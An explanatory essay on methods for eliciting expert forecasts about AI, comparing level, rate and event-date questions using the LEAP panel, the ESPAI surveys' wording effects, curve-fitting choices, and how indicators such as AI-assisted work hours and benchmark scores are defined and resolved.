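# Eliciting expert judgments about the levels, rates and trajectories of AI indicators

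## Asking for levels and rates instead of event dates

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a field to judge quantities that nobody can measure yet, usually by giving probabilities. The best-known AI surveys of this kind ask for dates, such as the year when machines will outperform people at every task. But many of the changes people expect from AI have no single arrival date. For these, a surveyor can ask what the level of a measured quantity will be on a given date, or how fast it is changing.

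"When will AI assist most work in the United States?" is an event-date question. "What share of US work hours will AI assist in 2030?" is a level question, and "How fast is that share growing?" is a rate question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked LEAP, the expert panel they run, the level question, and the median answer was 18%. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, the page of a small play-money prediction market on the same question, gives the panel's medians for 2025 and 2027 as 4% and 8%. These three levels imply a rate, with the share doubling in the first two years and then slowing to a doubling about every two and a half years. The 18% figure also implies that the median expert expects AI to assist most work only after 2030.

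Panels can also answer questions about rates directly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public how fast the US economy would grow. The median forecast in each group was 2.5% a year, whereas medium-run forecasts by government agencies and private firms are typically 2.0%.

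### Basic terms

An *indicator* is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly in the same way. One example is the share of all work hours that generative AI assists, which Bick and Blandin first found to be between 1 and 5 percent in a survey of US adults. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that the survey has since become quarterly. The *horizon* is the time between a forecast and the date it is about. A forecast made at the end of 2025 about the end of 2030 has a horizon of five years.

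A *probability distribution* assigns a chance to every value the indicator might take. Traders on the prediction market put 4% on a share below 5% of work hours in 2030, 11% on a share of 5–10%, 16% on 10–15%, 13% on 15–20% and 8% on 20–25%, with the rest of the probability on higher values. A *quantile* is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. The traders' chances for a share below 15% add up to 31%, so 15% is their 31% quantile. The *median* is the 50% quantile, which for these traders is about 24%.

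An *interval* runs from one quantile to another. LEAP asked its experts for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, and the medians of their answers were 9%, 18% and 28%. An expert who gave those numbers would be giving a 50% interval from 9% to 28%. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. If someone gives 50% intervals for twenty questions, about ten outcomes should fall inside them. If only six do, coverage is 30% and the intervals are too narrow.

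### From a level to a date and back

Write Y(t) for the level of an indicator at date t, and T for the first date on which it reaches some threshold x. Suppose the indicator never falls. If it has reached x by date t, it must still be at x or above on that date. And if it stands at x or above on date t, it must have got there by then. The two statements describe the same outcomes, so they have the same probability:

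P(T ≤ t) = P(Y(t) ≥ x)

An expert whose quantiles for 2030 are 9%, 18% and 28% has therefore also answered several questions about dates. The expert gives a 75% chance that AI assists at least 9% of work hours by 2030 and a 25% chance that it assists at least 28%, and the expert's median date for reaching 18% is 2030. The chance of reaching half of all hours by then must be below 25%, but three quantiles aren't enough to estimate it more precisely. Traders in the market gave a 20% chance to "other", which can only mean a share above 50%, since the listed ranges run from zero to 50%.

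A level question fixes the date and lets the value vary, while an event-date question does the reverse. If experts give levels for enough dates, an analyst can work out when they expect the indicator to reach any threshold, including one that nobody thought of when the survey ran.

People don't have the whole distribution in mind, and their answers to the two forms can be inconsistent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026 in which the institute's LEAP panel was asked about one indicator both ways. The indicator, tracked by the evaluation group METR, is the length of software task, in hours of human expert effort, that AI completes with 80% success. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters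 (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) and 3 among the public. Asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, the same groups gave medians of 2030, 2028 and 2037.

The public's forecast of the level was half an hour below the superforecasters', and its forecast of the date was nine years later. The experts' two medians are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the indicator would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or the two formats may have elicited different beliefs. The latter would not be surprising, since wording alone can change answers substantially in surveys of AI researchers.

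Some forecasters compute the date from an indicator instead of asking for it directly. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* fed answers from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into a model of when AI becomes transformative. The median arrival was 2036 with the model's default inputs, which had spending growing by 34% to 91% a year, and 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs, which had it growing by 6% to 11%. A date obtained this way is only as reliable as the model, but readers can see which assumption made it later.

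### What breaks the link

The equation requires an indicator that cannot fall. The best score any AI model has achieved on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, comes close, because a later, lower score does not replace the record. Murphy and colleagues therefore raised any forecast below the existing 19% to that figure, though their rules let them adjust or disqualify a score if the problems leaked into a model's training data. Job counts, however, can fall and recover. LEAP asked for the percentage change in white-collar jobs by January 2028 and by January 2031. If those jobs fell by 10% in 2029 and recovered within a year, the event would have happened, but the change measured on either date would not show it. For an indicator that can move both ways, the probability of reaching a threshold by date t is at least as large as the probability of being beyond it on that date,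 and may be much larger.

For work hours, the equation holds only roughly. AI use may well keep rising, but the indicator is estimated from a sample of people and can dip by chance.

A worse problem arises when nobody can define the threshold. AI use in "most work" could mean that most adults use AI for work, or that they use it for most work hours. By August 2025, 37.4% of US adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI for work, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, while the share of work hours was still in single digits. The first indicator could pass one half many years before the second. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most work, is even harder to define. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models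 under the researchers' direction, attributes part of the disagreement over AGI dates to differing definitions, but finds that much disagreement remains even when people share one.

A date forecast for AGI combines a view of how fast AI will improve with a view of how much improvement AGI requires. Questions about levels separate the two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. Epoch AI points out that these views don't have to go together, since a person can expect scores to climb quickly and still think human-level AI is a long way off.

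Surveyors have found ways to get a date anyway. LEAP specified AGI in terms of cost and performance against skilled professionals, and counted it as existing once more than half of the panelists agree that it does. The median expert gave that an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. That year is a forecast of when the panel's majority opinion will change. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) instead forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This threshold is much sharper than AGI, but it is an invented one and would be hard to observe from outside the company.

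Even a precisely defined threshold can exclude events the reader cares about. LEAP asked experts when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the order did not count because the models had already been released. A reader who wanted to know when governments would start restricting AI would probably have counted it.

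Some changes have no threshold. LEAP asked experts whether AI will make people better or worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, and 68.4% said worse. That answer can't be given as a date, and it isn't a level forecast yet because nobody has specified what to measure.

### Slow change, and what dates still do better

Growing dependence on AI and the loss of human influence over institutions are gradual changes that don't happen on a particular date. Any harm from dependence grows with the amount of dependence, so forecasts should estimate that amount. LEAP has one indicator of this kind, the share of US adults who say they use AI for companionship at least once a day. It was 6% in a July 2025 poll, and the median expert expects 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. Readers can use these forecasts without deciding at what point companionship becomes dependence.

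Influence over institutions is harder to measure with a level question because the indicators are still poor. LEAP's closest indicator is the number of authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies, currently two. The median expert expects about the same number in 2040, but gives roughly a 25% chance of four or more if AI progress is rapid. That number would not change if a government stayed formally democratic while its officials approved whatever an AI system recommended. The share of recommendations that officials overturn might reveal such a change, if someone collected the figure consistently.

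Level questions also give forecasters feedback sooner. METR measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, 2026, before the survey asking about METR's indicator had closed. That was near the median forecasts for the end of the year. A forecast of AGI with a median of 2050 gives forecasters little feedback for decades.

Event dates are still the better form for things that happen on a particular day, such as a mathematical proof or a disaster. The median expert in LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and a 62% chance that an AI-driven disaster would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Planners also need dates to know how much time they have. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI arrives within one to four years, much of the preparation they recommend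 would have to happen far faster or would come too late. They want agencies to reconsider their plans when an indicator crosses a set point, for instance when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. The useful forecast for a planner with such a trigger is the date when the indicator will cross it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month, with five or six forecasting questions each time. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $1,071,000 over two years for it, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*. Murphy and colleagues describe the groups that took part in the first three surveys, or waves:

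| Group | Members | Pay per survey | Median time spent | Weighted to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | about $167 | 44 minutes | the original list of experts |
| Superforecasters | 60 | about $83 | 90 minutes | no weighting |
| Public | 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes | the US population |

The experts comprise 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The organizers found candidates through citation rankings, top-rated conference papers, an existing panel of economists, the staff of leading AI companies and think tanks, and *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. They also let invitees recommend others. They recruited the superforecasters through the company Good Judgment, and the public group consists largely of people who had worked hard in the institute's earlier studies. Besides the flat fee, participants can win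 prizes for accuracy and for well-argued written explanations.

People with ties to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who answered. The share of employees of top AI labs fell from 18% to 8%. The organizers corrected for this by raking, which adjusts each person's weight until the sample matches the target on one characteristic after another, and they gave each of the four fields a quarter of the total weight. The headline results barely changed, which is somewhat reassuring. But of about 4,000 people on the expanded lists, 280 had completed a survey, and weighting by age or employer can't correct for whatever makes one economist in ten answer such an invitation while the others ignore it.

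LEAP's questions take three forms. Probability questions ask for the chance of an event, as with the Millennium Prize Problems. Quantile questions ask for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles of an indicator on fixed dates, and supply most of the level forecasts. Point-estimate questions ask for a single number, such as the percentage of panelists who will agree in 2030 that AI still has a given weakness.

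The first form is easy to confuse with the last. LEAP asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick "rapid progress" as the best description of the state of AI. The average answer was 23%, which the paper at first reported as a 23% chance of that scenario. But a forecaster who was certain that 23% of panelists would pick "rapid progress" would also answer 23%, while seeing almost no chance that it would be the most popular choice. The institute has since reworded the finding as a forecast of vote shares.

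## How wording changed the answers in surveys of AI researchers

Differences in wording have led AI researchers drawn at random from the same group to give dates decades apart for what looks like the same milestone. The best evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (October 2025). They invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, offering $50 each, and 2,778 took part.

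Only 7.6% of these respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when AI would reach human level, so many of the others probably worked out an answer as they filled in the form.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

For its timing questions, ESPAI asked a random half of respondents in how many years the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the *fixed-probabilities* wording). It asked the other half how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 50 years (the *fixed-years* wording). Each respondent saw the same wording throughout. Both wordings produce three pairs of a year and a probability, which are points on a curve showing how the chance of the milestone rises over time. Someone with a definite curve in mind would give answers that fit that curve under either wording.

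The most quoted milestone is high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition covers what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them. The 837 fixed-years respondents put the 50% date 34 years away, in 2057, while the 875 fixed-probabilities respondents put it 17 years away, in 2040. AI Impacts pooled the two groups to get its published date of 2047.

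Those dates come from fitted curves, but the raw answers also differ. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the medians:

| Milestone | Fixed probabilities: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed years: chance by each date |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

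The median estimate of the chance that AI could do every task within 20 years was 50% under one wording and 30% under the other. For the question about every occupation, the two groups' dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart. But the survey didn't ask the fixed-years group, who gave probabilities for set dates, about anything beyond 50 years, when their median was still 10%. Any 50% date for that group is therefore an extrapolation that depends on the curve the analyst chose.

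The effect is equally clear for a single job. Respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 50% that machines could do a retail salesperson's work by 2043. Among those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022, but they don't explain it. Some respondents may have contributed to it by misreading the fixed-years questions. These ask for cumulative chances, so the chance within 20 years has to include the chance within the first ten. About 200 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for cumulative chances, and some also gave answers that added up to 100%, as though they had divided the total among the periods. AI Impacts removed these answers, but it could have kept those of a respondent who divided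 the total as 10%, 30% and 60%, because they rise over time. A curve through those numbers rises too slowly.

The fixed-probabilities wording is also slanted, because asking when the chance will reach 90% presupposes that it will. Some respondents typed "never", but the form makes a number the more natural answer. The years listed in the other version may also hint at how far off the milestone is. Psychologists have studied similar contrasts in laboratory work on interval formats. ESPAI compared only the two complete wordings, so it cannot separate these causes.

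Wording affects comparisons between survey rounds less than it affects the dates themselves. The pooled date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 round to 2047 in the 2023 round. That shift is smaller than the difference between the two wordings, but both rounds used both wordings in equal shares, so wording can't account for it. Grace and colleagues also tested the shift among fixed-probabilities respondents alone and found it far too large to be due to chance. For the automation of every occupation, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 round, reports medians of 50, 100 and 200 years for the three probabilities, compared with 40, 70 and 100 years in 2023.

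In *FAQ*, a guide to the survey's methods, Grace explains that her team tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. The team found that answers were sensitive to wording, so it kept every version in later rounds. The newest results, from the 2024 round, are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought". Comparisons with earlier rounds are best made between answers to the same wording.

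### Every task or every occupation

ESPAI also asked a separate random group of 774 respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see what would stop them from doing every occupation, since an occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one large task. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same, or earlier. In each round it came out more than 60 years later:

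| Round | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The difference is much smaller for the dates given a 10% chance. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037. Yet the respondents asked about occupations gave later dates for two individual jobs, surgeon and AI researcher, than those asked about tasks gave for every task.

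The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expect to have machines that do everything better and then leave them mostly unused for generations, with AI doing the AI research for two of those generations. That future makes little sense, but the two dates it is based on come from different people, so perhaps no respondent believes in it.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they name two differences between the question blocks besides the definitions. One is that only the tasks question told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues without major disruption. That instruction seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap, because a great many researchers would have to expect a disruption that sets AI back by decades, and to have had it in mind when they answered.

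The other difference is a more promising explanation. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it. Someone who has just given a distant date for that occupation can't consistently give an earlier one for all occupations. If this is the cause, the later date isn't obviously the distorted one, because respondents who had to picture the hardest case may have thought more carefully than those who were asked only about "every task".

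Respondents may also have understood the words differently. "Task" can suggest a short, well-specified piece of work, perhaps done at a computer, whereas an occupation includes physical work and responsibility for whatever comes up. Respondents may also have taken "full automation of labor" to mean adoption, despite the instruction to think about feasibility.

AI Impacts varied the definition, the instruction and the preceding questions together, so the random assignment shows that the combination affected the answers but not which of the three changes did. A future round could find out with fairly little extra work by giving the instruction to half of the occupations group and dropping the questions about single jobs for half.

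Sarma and colleagues cite the 69-year gap as a framing effect, meaning a change in answers caused by wording alone. But they describe high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than ESPAI's definition sets. This makes the puzzle harder to see, because a long gap would be unsurprising between AI that does most professions passably and AI that does all of them better and more cheaply.

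Not every rewording had such an effect. ESPAI asked about human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, in three versions, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. The answers still weren't quite coherent. The median chance that AI advances cause such an outcome was 5%, but the median chance that they do so through humans losing control of AI, which is one way it could happen, was 10%. In another test, AI Impacts added an example about biased AI to a question on how much society should prioritize safety research, and detected no change in the answers among 1,329 respondents.

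### From three answers to one published date

The published ESPAI dates also depend on choices made after the survey closed. Grace and colleagues fitted a *gamma distribution*, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each respondent's three answers. They then averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year. The 50% date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two answers exactly, but generally not three. Adamczewski shows a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1, but whose fitted curve gives 99.98%, or odds of thousands to 1. The rule for choosing the best curve made the fits worse, because it penalized an error of five percentage points equally at 50% and at 99%. The chosen curve tended to match two answers closely and miss the 10% or 90% answer badly. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more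 than 15% of the data he examined.

He then replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the combined result hardly changed. So the gamma curves misrepresent what some individuals believe, but they don't explain the published dates.

The choice between mean and median matters much more. Fixed-years respondents gave a mean chance of 25% that machines could do every occupation within 50 years, but a median of 10%. A minority who give high probabilities pull the mean up, but how high they go does not affect the median. For later forecast years, most respondents are nearly certain, and a minority of doubters pull the mean down. A curve of medians therefore starts lower and ends higher than a curve of means, which makes the experts look more confident about the timing.

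Adamczewski compared his preferred analysis, which also merges the tasks and occupations questions with equal weight, with the earlier method:

| Questions and method | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

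His rerun of the old method gives 2110 for occupations, where Grace and colleagues have 2116. Averaging the first two curves would give an 80% date between 2110 and 2843. The merged analysis gives 2103, earlier than either curve does, because it switches from the mean to the median.

He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and general rules for pooling don't determine which is better for these data. The answers about occupations for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so a single number represents the views of very few respondents.

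Adamczewski is much more confident that charts should show how far respondents differ. For automation by 2048, the middle half of answers in his merged group ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance. The narrow band in the published charts is a 95% confidence interval for the average, which a casual reader could easily mistake for the range of opinion. Some of the spread in answers comes from the wording, since the merged group answered different versions of the question. Adamczewski grants that a purist could call expert opinion unstable instead of divided.

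He merges tasks and occupations because, he argues, readers will otherwise pick one. Of the 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven gave either date. Six of those gave only the date for every task, and one gave both. This is a real problem, but the merged date of 2073 is an odd solution. If the two groups pictured different things, it describes neither. A safer headline would give both dates, with the results for each wording beside them.

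### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Survey results can also be misworded after the experts have answered. Experts in LEAP forecast that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario in a vote among slow, moderate and rapid progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported this figure as the probability of rapid progress. Using a vote gives the question a definite answer, which a loose description of the future lacks.

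Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected, including a user called titotal, who later published a full account of the error. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute corrected both its report and the forum post.

How much the mistake matters depends on how well the panel would recognize rapid progress. Let p be an expert's probability that progress really is rapid. Suppose the expert thinks 70% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario if it were right, and 10% would choose it anyway if it were wrong. The expected share is then

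0.7p + 0.1(1 − p)

and setting this equal to 23% gives p ≈ 22%. In that case the original report was nearly correct. But if the expert thinks the shares would be 60% and 20%, the same answer of 23% gives p = 7.5%. LEAP's question doesn't reveal which of these an expert had in mind, so nobody can recover the probability from the answer.

The corrected wording makes clear that a scenario can match even if only some of the claims in its description are true. Even a unanimous vote for rapid progress would therefore not mean that everything in that scenario had happened. An institute that wants the probability of a particular claim has to ask about that claim separately.

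### Whether level questions escape the problem

A forecast of an indicator ties together a threshold, a date and a probability. The surveyor fixes two of them and asks the expert for the third:

| The surveyor fixes | The expert supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and probability | A date | In what year does the chance that AI assists half of work hours reach 50%? |
| Threshold and date | A probability | How likely is AI to assist at least half of work hours in 2030? |
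| Date and probability | A level | What share of work hours has a 50% chance of being exceeded in 2030? |

ESPAI's experiment compared the first two forms. The second, a fixed-years question, asks for the probability of reaching a level by a given year. If the indicator never falls, this is also a question about its level in that year. Surveyors who list several levels and ask for the chance of exceeding each are therefore using the format that made AI researchers' forecasts later. If the effect carries over, experts will give high levels lower probabilities than they would imply by naming dates.

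LEAP mostly uses the third form, which ESPAI did not test, so we don't know whether it leads to the earlier or the later dates. It can give different answers from the first form, as it did in the panel's two forecasts of METR's indicator. The prediction market on work hours used the second form and had a median of about 24% for 2030, compared with 18% from LEAP's experts. But different people answered, so the difference could have nothing to do with wording.

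Listed values can influence people's answers, just as listed years can. A market that groups every share above 50% into "other" may lead traders to think such shares are unlikely. The most extreme case that Grace and colleagues cite comes from the 2022 tournament on existential risk, where college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking, and were much lower when the surveyors had shown them the odds of some rare events.

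Wording should matter less in level questions, especially for forecasts over a year or two, because an expert who knows that the indicator is at 4%, and how fast it has grown, can reason from those numbers. A question about "every task" gives experts no comparable starting point. That wording matters less in level questions is still a guess, and a survey would have to check it by giving the second form to a random half of respondents and the third form to the other half.

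Ambiguity about what is measured is also easier to fix. Surveyors can measure both the share of adults who use AI at work and the share of work hours that AI assists, and readers can see that forecasts of the two don't contradict each other.

Neither Grace and colleagues nor Adamczewski tested which wording gives more accurate forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI experts expected too little progress over the previous 18 months. This doesn't establish that the fixed-probabilities wording, which gives earlier dates, is more accurate. When forecasts are generally too late, any change that makes them earlier will look like an improvement, even one that would make them too early in a period of slower progress.

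It has recently become possible to properly test which wording produced more accurate forecasts. The shortest span in ESPAI's fixed-years questions is ten years, which for the 2016 round ended in 2026. AI Impacts could judge which of that round's narrower tasks AI can now do, work out the chance that each wording group gave for 2026, and compare the two groups' accuracy.

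## Choosing the indicator, its dates and its starting value

A question about a measured quantity is harder to misread than one about machines doing "every task", but only if its writer carefully chooses five things: the quantity, the source that will settle the answer, the rule if that source stops or changes, the dates, and the history that experts see before they answer. LEAP's question about work hours is a useful example because Murphy and colleagues published its full text, and because one number in it was already out of date when the experts saw it.

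LEAP asked what percentage of US work hours generative AI would assist at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The answer was to come from a future edition of a study associated with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The experts saw a *baseline*, or current value, of 2.0%. A later edition of the same study put the share in late 2024 at 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%.

### What the indicator counts

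Redefining an indicator can change its value as much as years of real change. Suppose customers pay $70 billion a year for a company's AI models, and resellers keep $20 billion of it. The company's revenue is $70 billion if it counts all the sales and $50 billion if it counts only what it receives. A forecast of $60 billion would be too low or too high depending on the accounting, however well the forecaster had judged demand.

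Some series leave out most of what their names suggest. LEAP asked experts to forecast global private investment in AI, which was $130 billion in 2024, and their median forecast for 2030 was $260 billion. The series, from Our World in Data, covers investment in startups but omits companies' internal research, government funding and data centers. TechInformed puts the 2025 capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $412 billion. Not all of that was for AI, but it suggests that the omitted spending may well exceed the spending in the series. The $260 billion is therefore a reasonable forecast of startup funding, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it for total AI investment.

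The definition of work hours depends on a questionnaire. People who used generative AI for their job in the past week say whether they used it on one workday, more than one, or every workday. They also say how long they actively used it on those days: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four. If someone who works five days a week picks "more than one" and "one to four hours", their weekly total could be anywhere from 2 hours (two days of one hour each) to 16 hours (four days of four hours each). In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming add up the lowest and highest totals that the answers allow and publish the midpoint.

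The midpoint is a convention, and the true value could differ noticeably from it. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the indicator rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. That rise of 2.2 percentage points is less than half the width of the range for late 2024, but the trend is still informative if the midpoint is off by a similar proportion each time. The phrase "actively used" is a bigger worry for 2030, because if AI agents come to do more work unattended, the share of hours in which people actively use AI could level off while AI's contribution keeps growing.

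Narrower indicators are also noisier. Among people in life, physical and social science occupations, the same measure rose from 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.7% two quarters later, then fell to 10.1%. Each survey includes few of these workers, so much of that movement is probably chance, which no expert could have forecast.

The baseline should use the same definition that will be used to resolve the question. LEAP's 6% baseline for daily AI companionship came from a poll that didn't define "companionship". But LEAP will accept later polls about companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. More people would probably say yes to that longer list, so the indicator could rise without anyone changing their behavior.

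LEAP dropped one question because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. The question asked what percentage of weekly teaching time American schoolchildren would spend using AI tools. The background information put total teaching time at about 28 hours a week but had no figure for time spent using AI tools. Instead it quoted surveys in which 75% of students worldwide had used AI and 49% of American students used ChatGPT for schoolwork at least weekly. These figures probably added to the confusion, because they were percentages of students and the forecast was for a percentage of hours.

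### Scores that stop at 100%

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, make convenient indicators because anyone with access to the problems can score a new model. But no score can exceed 100%. LEAP's median forecasts for FrontierMath were 31% for the end of 2025, 55% for 2027 and 75% for 2030, and 23% of the experts expected at least 90% by 2030. At that level the benchmark can measure little further progress, so two experts who both answer 97% may disagree greatly about what AI will be able to do in mathematics.

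The ceiling also squeezes the quantiles together. An expert who gives 93%, 97% and 99% appears very sure about the future but may have no idea whether AI will barely pass the test or far surpass every living mathematician, since both futures produce a score close to 100%.

Evaluators also tend to lose interest in a test that every model passes. LEAP planned for this by having the Forecasting Research Institute settle its FrontierMath question with at least three outside experts if nobody has reported a score in the year before the settlement date. Adding harder problems would raise the benchmark's ceiling but make it a different indicator. When Epoch AI added a fourth tier of problems, LEAP kept its question to the original three.

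Regularly replacing a benchmark's problems also has a drawback, because a high score on one set can put a lower limit on the answer. LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark whose problems change over time, and counted the best score on any set. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set after the survey closed, so the answer can no longer be below 33%.

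A reader pointed out in a comment under the post that 33% meant five problems out of 15. With so few problems, a model with a 20% chance of solving each one would score 33% or more by luck on about one set in six. Given four sets, it would do so at least once about half the time. A rule that keeps the best score therefore pushes the indicator up even when models aren't improving.

The length of task that AI can complete has no upper limit, so experts who expect very different progress can give very different answers in hours. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which extrapolates it to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. The measure is difficult to estimate because METR needs tasks long enough that the best models fail at them, and a good estimate of how long each one takes a person. The paper tests how much errors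 in those times would shift its extrapolated dates, and warns that such task sets may be a poor guide to what AI can do in real work.

For forecasts a year or two ahead, a benchmark on which scores are still well below the maximum is fine and cheaper to run. For 2030, an indicator without a ceiling is much safer. A share, such as the share of work hours, cannot exceed 100%, but at 6.3% it is still far from that limit.

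### Settling the answer

LEAP's work-hours question has a sensible order of fallbacks. If the St. Louis Fed study ends, the organizers will choose a similar national survey. If they find none, they will ask LEAP's panel for a *nowcast*, its best estimate of the present value. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which such pooled expert estimates proved accurate. But panelists who have relied on an outdated baseline for years may repeat it in the nowcast. The AI companionship question has a better last resort, because the institute will run its own survey of at least 1,000 adults, with wording as close as possible to the earlier polls.

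Organizers can replicate a study only if its method is public. LEAP asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, and promised to repeat an existing study if the original researchers did not. That study identifies such papers partly by an unreleased list of keywords. LEAP's organizers would have to rebuild the list from a description, and a somewhat different list would give a different share.

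The phrase "a future iteration of the St. Louis Fed study" in LEAP's rule is also too loose, because it would not determine which estimate to use if the bank's economists had produced two for the same date. TechInformed reports another of their estimates, 5.2% of work hours in January and February 2026. Some of the gap between that and the 6.3% for the second quarter may be real growth.

Naming the exact series is not enough either, because statisticians revise their figures. The US government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's economic growth about a month after the quarter ends, then changes it as fuller data arrive. A forecast can be right by the first estimate and wrong by the third. The study behind LEAP's question changed in a similar way. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, gave the range in the top row, and three later editions raised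 it:

| Edition | Share of work hours | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 0.5–3.5% | 2.0% |
| February 2025 | 1–5% | 3.0% |
| June 2025 | 1.3–5.4% | 3.35% |
| October 2025 | 1.6–6.6% | 4.1% |

Some of the increase comes from newer data. The September 2024 edition used a survey from August of that year, and the February edition added one from November. But even the October 2025 edition describes late 2024, so growth in AI use after that can explain little of the doubling.

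Question writers can guard against revisions by naming a *vintage*, the version of the data that was public on a particular day. The St. Louis Fed keeps an archive of vintages, and its *Real-Time Population Survey* page in that archive includes the work-hours series, so anyone can check years later what the series showed on the named day.

### Calendar dates and rolling horizons

LEAP asks about fixed calendar dates. Each time it repeats a question about the end of 2030, the horizon is shorter, so experts should grow more certain even if they have learned nothing surprising. A *rolling* horizon always has the same length, such as two years from the day of the survey.

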